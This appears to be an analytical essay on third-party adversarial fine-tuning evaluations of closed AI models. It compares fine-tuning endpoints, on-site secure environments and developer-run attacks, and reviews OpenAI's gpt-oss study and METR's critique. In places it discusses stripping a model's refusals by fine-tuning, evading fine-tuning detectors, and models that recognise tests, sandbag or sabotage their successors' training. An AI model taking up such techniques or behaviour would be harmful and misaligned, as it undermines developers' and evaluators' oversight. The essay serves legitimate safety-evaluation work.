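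An evaluator can check whether the adapter is limiting the attack by repeating the run at a higher rank. If the score keeps rising from rank 32 to 64 to 128, the adapter was too small and the result understates the danger. The evaluator could also run the same attack on a comparable open-weight model, once with an adapter and once with full-parameter training. A large gap between the two would be a reason to ask the developer for full-parameter training on the closed model. Both checks require extra runs, and even if the score stays flat across ranks, full-parameter training could still produce a different result.

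### Why a customer endpoint gives the wrong answer

To test what someone who stole the weights could do, an evaluator has to fine-tune the model on data that the developer's filters are designed to reject, such as direct answers to dangerous questions. Screening should reject the job, and if it runs anyway, the developer's safety checks should block a model that has learned to give such answers. Evaluators are therefore least likely to be allowed to test the models on which the attack worked best.

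Better detection of adversarial fine-tuning would make this problem worse. Egler, Schulman and Carlini's *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* presents an AI agent that investigates fine-tuning jobs before the customer can use the tuned model. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training data, question the original and tuned models, run 330 harmful prompts, and write code. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

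Egler and colleagues tested an auditing agent in October 2025 on 13 models tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight had undergone published attacks that pass ordinary content moderation, and five had undergone harmless training. The agent audited each model 20 times. At a threshold where 1% of the audits of harmless models raised a false alarm, the agent detected the attack in 56.2% of the audits of attacked models. At the same false-alarm rate, the detection rate was 23.1% from reading the training data alone and 19.4% from using the harmful prompts alone.

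Some of the false alarms had a basis. For example, a model tuned on a language with little training data sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests. Detection improved when another agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving a final score. That agent caught 49.4% of the attacks without any false alarms, while a single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%.

These rates are rough because the 1% false-alarm rate represents one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, and those audits covered only five models. A developer would also have many more honest customers than malicious ones. If one job in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 jobs would include 100 attacks, and the detector would catch about 56 of them. It would also flag about 999 honest jobs, so roughly 19 flags in 20 would be false. The developer could hardly close an account because of a flag alone, so someone would have to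 review the flagged jobs by hand.

Every job an evaluator submits is an attack. If the detector treated these jobs like those in the experiment, it would stop more than half of them, and each stopped job would use up some of the evaluator's week waiting for a reviewer. The jobs that got through would be a biased sample, because their data or results would look the least harmful.

An evaluator testing what a malicious customer could do should leave the developer's filters on, because the customer would face them too. To learn what someone who stole the weights could do, the evaluator needs to turn the filters off. Running the same attack both ways would show how much of the developer's protection comes from the model and how much from the filters.

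After an outright rejection, the evaluator at least knows that something went wrong. Egler and colleagues also mention defences from the research literature that alter the training instead, by mixing safety examples into the customer's data, removing problematic examples, or steering the model away from undesirable concepts as it learns. A developer could use any of these without the customer noticing. The job would finish normally, the tuned model would do poorly on the dangerous task, and the evaluator would take this as evidence of safety. *TamperBench*'s comparison of a diluted attack with a full-strength one suggests that the error could be large.

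### What an exemption would switch off

An exemption from the developer's safeguards has to cover every stage, from screening the data to querying the finished model. Before training, the developer would have to stop screening the evaluator's data and lift any caps on examples or training steps that a real attacker would not face. During training, it must not add data, remove data or steer the process. After training, it may run safety checks and record the results, but it must not withhold the model because of them. When the evaluator queries the model, the developer has to turn off the filters on prompts and answers, and any automatic suspension of accounts that make dangerous requests. The job should also start from a model without safety mitigations.

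Charnock and colleagues classify the ability to query a model without refusal training and to disable the filters as black-box access, because the evaluator still only sends prompts. They place unfiltered fine-tuning one level deeper. An agreement should name each of these permissions, because one that promises only "fine-tuning access" could allow unfiltered training but leave on a filter that hides the trained model's answers.

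A privileged endpoint lets a dishonest evaluator, or anyone who steals an evaluator's login, reach the most dangerous version of the model remotely. This is a serious risk and a reason to keep the number of privileged accounts small.

But it does not require putting the filters back. Charnock and colleagues suggest controls from other industries, including temporary accounts that close automatically, permissions limited to what each person's role requires, and logs of who connected and what they did. Tinker lets users set a saved checkpoint to expire after anywhere from an hour to ten years, and an endpoint for evaluators could require a short expiry. These controls do not change the training, so they do not weaken the test. Logs do have a drawback for the evaluator, because they record its data and methods on the developer's machines.

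### What can leak in each direction

An evaluator may still be able to learn about a model's weights when they stay on the server. A model computes the probabilities for its next token from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to infer details such as the length of that list, which would reveal something about the model's size and design. They consider access to gradients and internal states riskier still, citing research on recovering internal parameters, the layer that represents the model's vocabulary and, in some settings, weights.

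How much information about the model leaks depends on what the interface returns. In Tinker's procedure for custom losses, the user receives log-probabilities only for the tokens they requested. The server computes the weight gradients and applies the update, so the user does not need to see the gradients. Thinking Machines Lab nonetheless lists gradients among the results of its ordinary training call. The developer of a closed model could return only the loss.

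A developer could also cap the number of log-probabilities it returns per day, round them, or watch for query patterns that serve no purpose in an evaluation. Rounding would make the gradient of a custom loss slightly wrong, and too low a cap would shorten the attack. Evaluators who want only supervised training do not need log-probabilities, so the developer could reserve them for those who can explain why they need them.

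Information also flows from the evaluator to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one where each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. It counts what each party is doing, and how, as information worth protecting. Fine-tuning through an endpoint fits the definition because the evaluator needs to use the weights, and the developer's machines need the evaluator's training data in readable form.

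A loop endpoint protects the evaluator somewhat better than a job endpoint. On OpenAI's service, the customer uploads the grader, so the developer holds the scoring rules. A Tinker user scores answers locally and sends only the resulting numbers, and a custom loss function also stays local. The prompts and training examples still reach the server, as do the final test questions once the evaluator runs them on the tuned model. An evaluator can withhold those questions until training is over so that the developer can't prepare for them in that round, but it will need new questions for the next one.

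The endpoint itself also offers no proof that it served the promised model or that the training ran as requested.

### Who has had this kind of access

Outside researchers have fine-tuned closed models as customers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, for example, used 13 models, all fine-tuned from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's public interface. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, anyone could use OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning after their organisation passed an identity check, which required photographs of a person's ID and face. The post recommended the service for safety research despite important limitations.

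These researchers worked under the rules for customers, with the filters on, and mostly on models behind the frontier. In November 2025, Anthropic's leading model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the only Claude model the Future of Life Institute listed for fine-tuning was the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5, but customers could fine-tune only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Results on such models are weak evidence of what a thief could do with the newest one.

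Fine-tuning as a customer is also becoming harder. Since 2 July 2026, OpenAI has refused new training jobs from organisations that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 14 January 2027, it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including customers' tuned versions. An evaluator who relied on this service will need a separate agreement with OpenAI.

Evaluators with special access have usually received shallower access than fine-tuning requires. Charnock and colleagues (January 2026) surveyed published evaluation reports and found that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, which excludes fine-tuning. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research (2026) notes that companies grant pre-release access voluntarily. On this evidence, little has been published about privileged fine-tuning. Evaluators may have had such access under unpublished agreements,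 but outsiders cannot learn from those what the restrictions were or how well the tests worked.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its adversarial fine-tuning rather than carry out their own. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it did so because worst-case experiments on this scale need infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major laboratories.

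The point about infrastructure is weaker than it looks because a loop endpoint supplies the infrastructure. Tinker's users train models with more than a trillion weights from a computer without a graphics processor. A developer that can run the attack on its own cluster could let an evaluator's program direct it there. Expertise is harder to supply. Evaluators would still need to know how to design good rewards for a biology task and notice when a run has gone wrong. They could hire people with that experience, but few people would get much practice while companies kept such tests to themselves.

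OpenAI's newest arrangements bring evaluators into the company instead. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks and review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

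## Working inside the developer's secure environment

In a secure research environment, evaluators work on the developer's own network instead of sending requests over the internet. They can run their own programs alongside the weights but cannot copy the weights out. Statistics offices in several countries let researchers analyse confidential tax and health records in a similarly controlled setting, where staff check every table before releasing it.

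### How the environment works

Details will differ between companies, but a reasonable design would work like this:

1. The evaluators work in a room on the developer's premises, on laptops that the developer owns and has configured. The machines that can reach the weights have no connection to the public internet.
2. Each evaluator has a personal account with limited rights. It might let them start training jobs on two agreed checkpoints, read certain records and write to one project folder.
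3. The evaluators bring in their training data and test questions through a transfer point, where security staff scan the files for malware.
4. They write a training program. A member of the developer's staff may read it before it runs, to make sure it does not copy the weights anywhere it shouldn't.
5. The program runs on the developer's cluster and saves the trained checkpoint inside the environment, where the evaluators can query it. The system logs every login, command and opened file.
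6. When the evaluators want to take out scores, graphs or transcripts, a reviewer inspects them first. Everything else stays behind, and the developer deletes the trained checkpoints when the project ends.

Reading every program before it runs is slow. If each approval takes a working day, a six-week project allows about 30 rounds of changing the attack and trying again. Inspecting only what leaves the environment delays the results but not the experiments, so it suits a fine-tuning test better, provided that the programs have no other way to send data out.

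This inspection is easier than it sounds because frontier models are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If evaluators may take out at most 100 megabytes a day, removing the whole model would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years. Compressing it to a quarter of its size would still leave almost 14 years. An adapter might fit within the daily limit, but it is useless without the original weights. The limit does not protect secrets that fit on a single page, such as a training recipe, because an evaluator can remember them. The developer has to rely on contracts and on the people it lets in to protect those.

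Evaluators may also prefer not to hold a frontier model. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key METR used to query public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive either time, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A copy of an unreleased model on its servers would have made METR a much more attractive target.

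### Full training and work on the internals

With a common setup, full-parameter training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, including the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A trillion-weight model therefore needs about 16 terabytes, which would fill 200 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An evaluator on site can use the machines the developer already has, along with its software for dividing the work among them. The new checkpoint stays on the developer's disks beside the original.

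Working on site gives evaluators access to the model's internals, which is a larger advantage than full-parameter training because a good endpoint can offer that too. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each produces a list of 8,192 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number. That comes to about 1.6 megabytes per token, or 1.6 terabytes for a million tokens. Sending this data to an outside evaluator would be slow and could reveal a lot about how the developer built the model. On site, the evaluator's program can read the numbers where they are and write out a short result, such as which parts of the network respond to questions about pathogens.

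The evaluator can also edit the training program, for example to try a method published the week before or to act on the model's internal states during training, which Tinker's interface does not allow. If a run goes wrong, engineers who know the training software may be in the same building. Their help would ease the shortage of expertise that OpenAI gave as a reason for keeping its gpt-oss attacks in-house.

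All of this depends on the permissions on the evaluator's account. An evaluator whose account can only query a model cannot train it, even if they work alongside the people who did.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore shows the material to outsiders, who report evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that they can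 use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI announced its pilots with four organisations a month later, on 16 November. Its protocols include what OpenAI calls a secure, on-site environment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, and Transluce published its own.

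| Arrangement | Staff and time | Models and records | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Internal systems, on nearly the same terms as the risk-assessment team | Company hardware and internal tools |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | In the first stage, selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Tools and computing power for independent tests |
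| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | In the first, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Searches, analyses and elicitation experiments of METR's choosing, within agreed limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests; many transcripts | OpenAI's devices and computing power, and some of Transluce's own tools and tests |
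| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who specialise in models' internals | The internal workings of models | Goodfire's own analysis platform |

These arrangements differ in how much access they give evaluators. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to give evaluators the same level of access as employees. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this work looks a lot like contract work.

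Some of METR's reports from the same weeks suggest what deeper access can provide. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data for an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Even so, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review should not count as a product of the new access, because METR had taken on the work before the October announcement and the reviewers saw only the internal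 risk report.

### Whether the evaluators may fine-tune

Not every employee at an AI company can start a training run on a frontier model, so "employee-like access" does not necessarily let METR's team fine-tune Claude. The comparison with Anthropic's risk-assessment team is more specific, but it does not settle the question, because it is not established that that team can fine-tune models or that METR's near-equal access extends to training jobs.

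OpenAI's terms for METR refer to "sampling relevant checkpoints", which means querying them. The terms also let METR design elicitation experiments. Elicitation can include training, but the quoted terms mention no use of the checkpoints other than sampling.

Under its terms, Apollo Research is to receive the tools and computing power needed for independent testing. That could include fine-tuning, but the quoted list does not mention it. OpenAI describes Goodfire's work as analyzing model internals to help monitor and debug training runs, and does not mention retraining. Transluce's published terms do not mention fine-tuning either. Its staff may run some of their own tests and ask for more access, so they could request a training run, and OpenAI would decide whether to allow it.

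OpenAI's wider principles for outside assessors also leave unclear whether assessors could fine-tune its models. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to have grey-box access when they test its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues use that term for a level of access that includes fine-tuning, but OpenAI uses it for tests of whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent the model from helping with cyberattacks or biological threats. Assessors can run such tests with prompts alone.

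The OpenAI pilots also differ in purpose from a fine-tuning test. Assessors mostly examine whether models deceive people or work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice. An assessor could answer those questions thoroughly without learning what someone who stole the weights could train the model to do.

### Access before the final checkpoint

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, although OpenAI has supported some outside tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that waiting until the final checkpoint is too late. Its main example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to the paper, the incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

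Apollo Research gives three reasons for evaluators to work inside the developer's environment. First, some of the most serious risks may arise while the developer is using a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave differently as a result.

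OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives some evidence for the last of these. It describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developer to remove the ability. The model still answered correctly. This result is still reassuring, but less so because in 52% of those samples the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control version.

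Apollo Research is concerned with models that scheme against their developers, so its argument does not automatically apply to fine-tuning tests. Its point about internal use still applies, because a thief can steal a model as soon as a useful checkpoint exists. If a company uses a model internally for three months and the fine-tuning test takes place the week before release, the company guards the weights for those months without knowing how dangerous they would be if stolen.

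Early access would also give evaluators time to prepare. They could use an earlier checkpoint to fix faulty training data, find suitable learning rates and discard ineffective attacks, then run the best attacks as soon as the final checkpoint arrived. They would still need to test the final checkpoint because the model may have changed.

A series of checkpoints would also let evaluators compare results across training. Suppose they fine-tune three checkpoints on the same 500 demonstrations, and the tuned versions score 40%, 55% and, for the final checkpoint, 30% on a dangerous task. The drop might mean that later training damaged the ability, that a new safeguard resists this attack, or that the model has started to underperform on purpose. The evaluators could not tell which from the scores alone, but they would know to use their remaining attempts to investigate the drop. With only the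 final checkpoint, they might have accepted 30% as an accurate measure of the model's ability.

An early checkpoint may also predate refusal training, in which case evaluators could use it as an unmitigated model, but a low score on it would be weak evidence about the finished model.

### The developer's control over the test

Working on site exposes the evaluators' methods even more than using an endpoint does, because the developer can also see their draft programs and failed attempts. The developer could use this information to prepare its next model for the same attack.

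As with an endpoint, evaluators can hold back the final test questions until training is over. The developer could also restrict the logs to security staff who do not work on models. These measures help, but evaluators cannot easily check who reads the logs. Evaluators working on the developer's laptop also cannot prove which model answered, though sealed processor enclaves might help.

The developer also supplies the computing power, which partly determines how strong the attack can be. In the AISI tests of hacking ability that OpenAI's playbook cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report such a score as a lower bound and state the budget. Those tests involved no fine-tuning, but the same advice applies to the number and length of training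 runs.

A project can quickly run out of time. Suppose one full-length run takes 12 hours on the processors that the developer has set aside. Forty runs with different settings, the number *TamperBench* used for each attack on each model, would take 20 days. A six-week project could then test two kinds of attack, and testing nine would take about six months. With a quarter of the processors, a single attack might take 80 days. The evaluator should therefore agree on a number of full-length runs in advance, since a promise of "compute" doesn't specify how many runs will be possible.

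Short projects can still find problems. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises from 2026 that both found new vulnerabilities. In the first, one METR staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In the second, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring system. However, three weeks of unsuccessful fine-tuning would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

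Tests run on the developer's premises are also hard for others to repeat. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access. The developer could preserve the original checkpoint, the training program and the data inside the environment so that a second team could rerun the attack, but that team would still need the developer's permission to enter.

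The developer can also refuse a request. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Access soon became an issue in Apollo's own pilot. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

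The main safeguard offered is disclosure. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disclosure increases the harm a refusal does to OpenAI's reputation and lets readers discount the findings accordingly, but it cannot replace an experiment that OpenAI declined to allow.

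Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access than in the pilot, but have not settled the details. If that assessment is to cover what a thief could do with the weights, the agreement will need to explicitly include fine-tuning and specify the checkpoints and the number of runs.

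## Attacks run by the developer under outside oversight

When the developer's staff carry out the attack, how well outside evaluators can judge their work depends on what the developer lets the evaluators see and decide.

### Four degrees of oversight

The lightest form of oversight is a review on paper. Evaluators read a description of the attack and check that the training data suit the task and that the tests measure the ability that matters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, calls this a methodology review and considers it most valuable early on, while the design can still change. For instance, a reviewer might notice that a test of skill at making biological weapons measures general knowledge of microbiology instead. A review can catch a badly designed attack, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it cannot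 catch errors in carrying out the design. Reviewers would miss a bug that made the training program skip half the data, because it would not change the description they read.

Reviewers also need more information than developers usually publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. These were among the most detailed reports of that spring, but each contained useful details that the others left out.

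Evaluators have more influence if they specify part of the attack. They might supply the training examples, write the reward, or set a rule for when training may stop. The developer then cannot choose easy conditions for that part. Suppose the evaluators require the developer to keep doubling the length of the run until a doubling adds less than two points to the score. The developer cannot stop after one short run with a favorable result, but could still choose a learning rate so low that the model barely learns. The score would then level off almost immediately and satisfy the rule.

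An evaluator who watches the run or reads its logs can check how well the developer carried out the attack. Logs can show the starting checkpoint, the settings and the reward after every batch. A reward that is still climbing at the last step suggests that training stopped too soon, and one that never changes may mean that the grading program is broken. With a full list of runs, the evaluator can also see whether the developer reported its strongest attack. These checks assume that the logs are genuine, but the developer's own machines write them.

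Evaluators can also test the tuned model themselves, with their own questions and tools, so they don't have to rely on the developer's scores. If the developer's staff prompted the model badly, the evaluators may get better results from it. But they can't tell from their scores whether the developer trained the model well, because an undertrained model will do badly even on a properly run test.

Each form of oversight gives outsiders different information, so someone who has only read the plan may know more about the strength of the attack than someone who has only tested the tuned model. The Forum also describes replication, in which outsiders rerun a developer's tests to check the results. To replicate a fine-tuning attack in full, they would have to repeat the training, which would require a fine-tuning endpoint, on-site access at the developer or the weights.

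### The attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is an example of a developer-run attack. OpenAI was about to publish the weights and wanted to know whether an attacker could train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to what it calls High capability. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had a seven-figure budget, enough to buy a substantial fraction of the computing time used to train gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI puts the original training at 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, a million dollars would buy 500,000 hours, nearly a quarter of that. The researchers studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out the ability to speed up AI research because gpt-oss was not close to the danger level in that area, and they thought a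 little more training was unlikely to change that.

The attacks relied mainly on reinforcement learning, with the same software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. One version of gpt-oss received only the training to reduce refusals. Comparing it with the fully tuned versions helps separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability to do so.

The biology training included web browsing because earlier work at OpenAI had found that it substantially improved scores on biological risk tests. The data combined public question sets, internal sets on subjects such as organic chemistry, and the browsing tasks behind OpenAI's Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so the researchers took protocols from the internet, had o3 insert errors, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

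They used four main tests. In the table, a consensus score is the score of the experts' most common answers, and a score at the 80th percentile is one that about a fifth of the experts beat.

| Test | Task | Expert level | Tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two levels, one point above o3 |
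| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory protocol | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both levels and below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below that level and below o3 |

The one-point lead over o3 was probably noise. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint. In OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the release version, o3 came first on that test as well.

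The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than this version of o3, it was presumably below High too.

OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would be more dangerous than the best open models already available. The tuned model was generally more capable than DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but often only slightly. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and had its clearest lead on TroubleshootingBench. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss would add.

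SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, tested the tuned model with question sets, design problems, tasks for AI agents and manual probing. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the model generally better than an untuned DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable and less thorough than o3. On that evidence alone, gpt-oss would have advanced open models somewhat. OpenAI based its conclusion that the advance would not be significant on its own later comparison with Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two models released after SecureBio had finished.

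OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biological datasets before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini. In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way as gpt-oss's and found that the two models did about equally well in biology. They suggest that an attacker might gain little, at least quickly, by putting the biological text back. This evidence is indirect because it compares two different models. Nobody put the text back, and the researchers say that doing so might raise the maximum capability an attacker could reach.

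The cybersecurity attack achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or system to retrieve hidden text, and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. On that test, the tuned model scored three points below o3 and slightly above the original model, a gain within the margin of error. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The team also tried supervised training on successful solutions and two ways of choosing the best of several attempts, but no method added more than four points.

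Wallace and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing hardly helped. Second, most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far that would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of challenges solved within *k* attempts:

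share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. If the attempts were independent, α would be 1. On this curve the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The researchers think that many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter one who wanted to stay hidden on a live system.

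OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the tuned models had not reached High capability in either field. The researchers acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple. For example, the hacking data included no real software flaws still unknown to the software's makers.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three parties it describes as external safety experts (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) to review the method, but not to repeat the attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation".

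METR published its account in October 2025. OpenAI had initially sent METR an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a tuned o4-mini, the closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. The reviewers then questioned the researchers in a session that lasted an hour, according to the model card. METR's list of initial materials includes no training logs, and the transcripts came from a different model than the one OpenAI was about to release. METR read the published paper to check what OpenAI had changed.

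OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could propose. A recommendation had to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. This kept the advice practical, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no such deadline and could, for example, recruit specialists to write a large new dataset, which would probably take longer. OpenAI also did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biotechnology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

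Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Seven of the 17 were about elicitation, six were requests for more tests, three were requests for information, and one was a suggested mitigation. Several concerned ProtocolQA. On METR's reading, o3 had beaten experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, so the result of that one test might determine whether a model counted as High.

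OpenAI changed the attack in response to the review. It corrected errors in ProtocolQA that had inflated the scores, and reran every model. It added the training data with deliberately faulty protocols, and wrote TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that are not available online. It also tried stronger software around the model in the hacking tests and checked its training settings with other researchers at the company. The final results are considerably better evidence than the original design would have produced.

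OpenAI and METR give different counts of the recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. In the model card, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. These totals don't fit METR's. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, the other reviewers sent only five, yet six of the 12 urgent ones would have to be theirs. The two organisations must have divided or labelled the recommendations differently.

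The model card lists three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined. The first was to let the model choose the best of several attempts across all the tests, which OpenAI thought would add little. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it as a unique signal. The third was to run a comparison showing how far open models could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the questions in most of these tests.

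METR's most serious remaining concern was the danger threshold. It had asked for clear criteria for High capability, and OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, explain the reasons for them or say how it had registered them. METR therefore counted this recommendation as only partially addressed and its other five urgent recommendations as implemented.

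Without a stated threshold, outsiders can check a model's scores and still not know whether it passed. On the tacit knowledge test, for example, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none reached the consensus score of 80%. The tuned gpt-oss would therefore have crossed a threshold of 63% but not one of 80%.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its text to OpenAI for review and approval. It says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked for one material edit because METR's discussion of the threshold criteria had mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in some way relevant to the thresholds, but not how.

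### What carries over to a closed model

The method carries over well to closed models, since OpenAI had already used it on o4-mini without publishing that model's weights. The comparisons are harder to transfer. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little because similar open models existed. That argument would fail for a leading closed model, because a thief who stole it would have something much better than anything available for download. OpenAI could also compare the tuned gpt-oss with o3, a stronger model that it had already judged to be below High. A developer testing its most capable model has no stronger one to compare it with, so it has to rely on the threshold alone, and outsiders could not see OpenAI's threshold.

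The 2025 comparison is out of date. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A fine-tuning test of such a model would have to measure how easily a thief could remove its safeguards and how much more capable further training could make it. The small gains on gpt-oss are a poor guide to how much such a model would improve. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from a lack of general competence, and a model that has overcome them might gain more from specialist training, or might have little left to gain.

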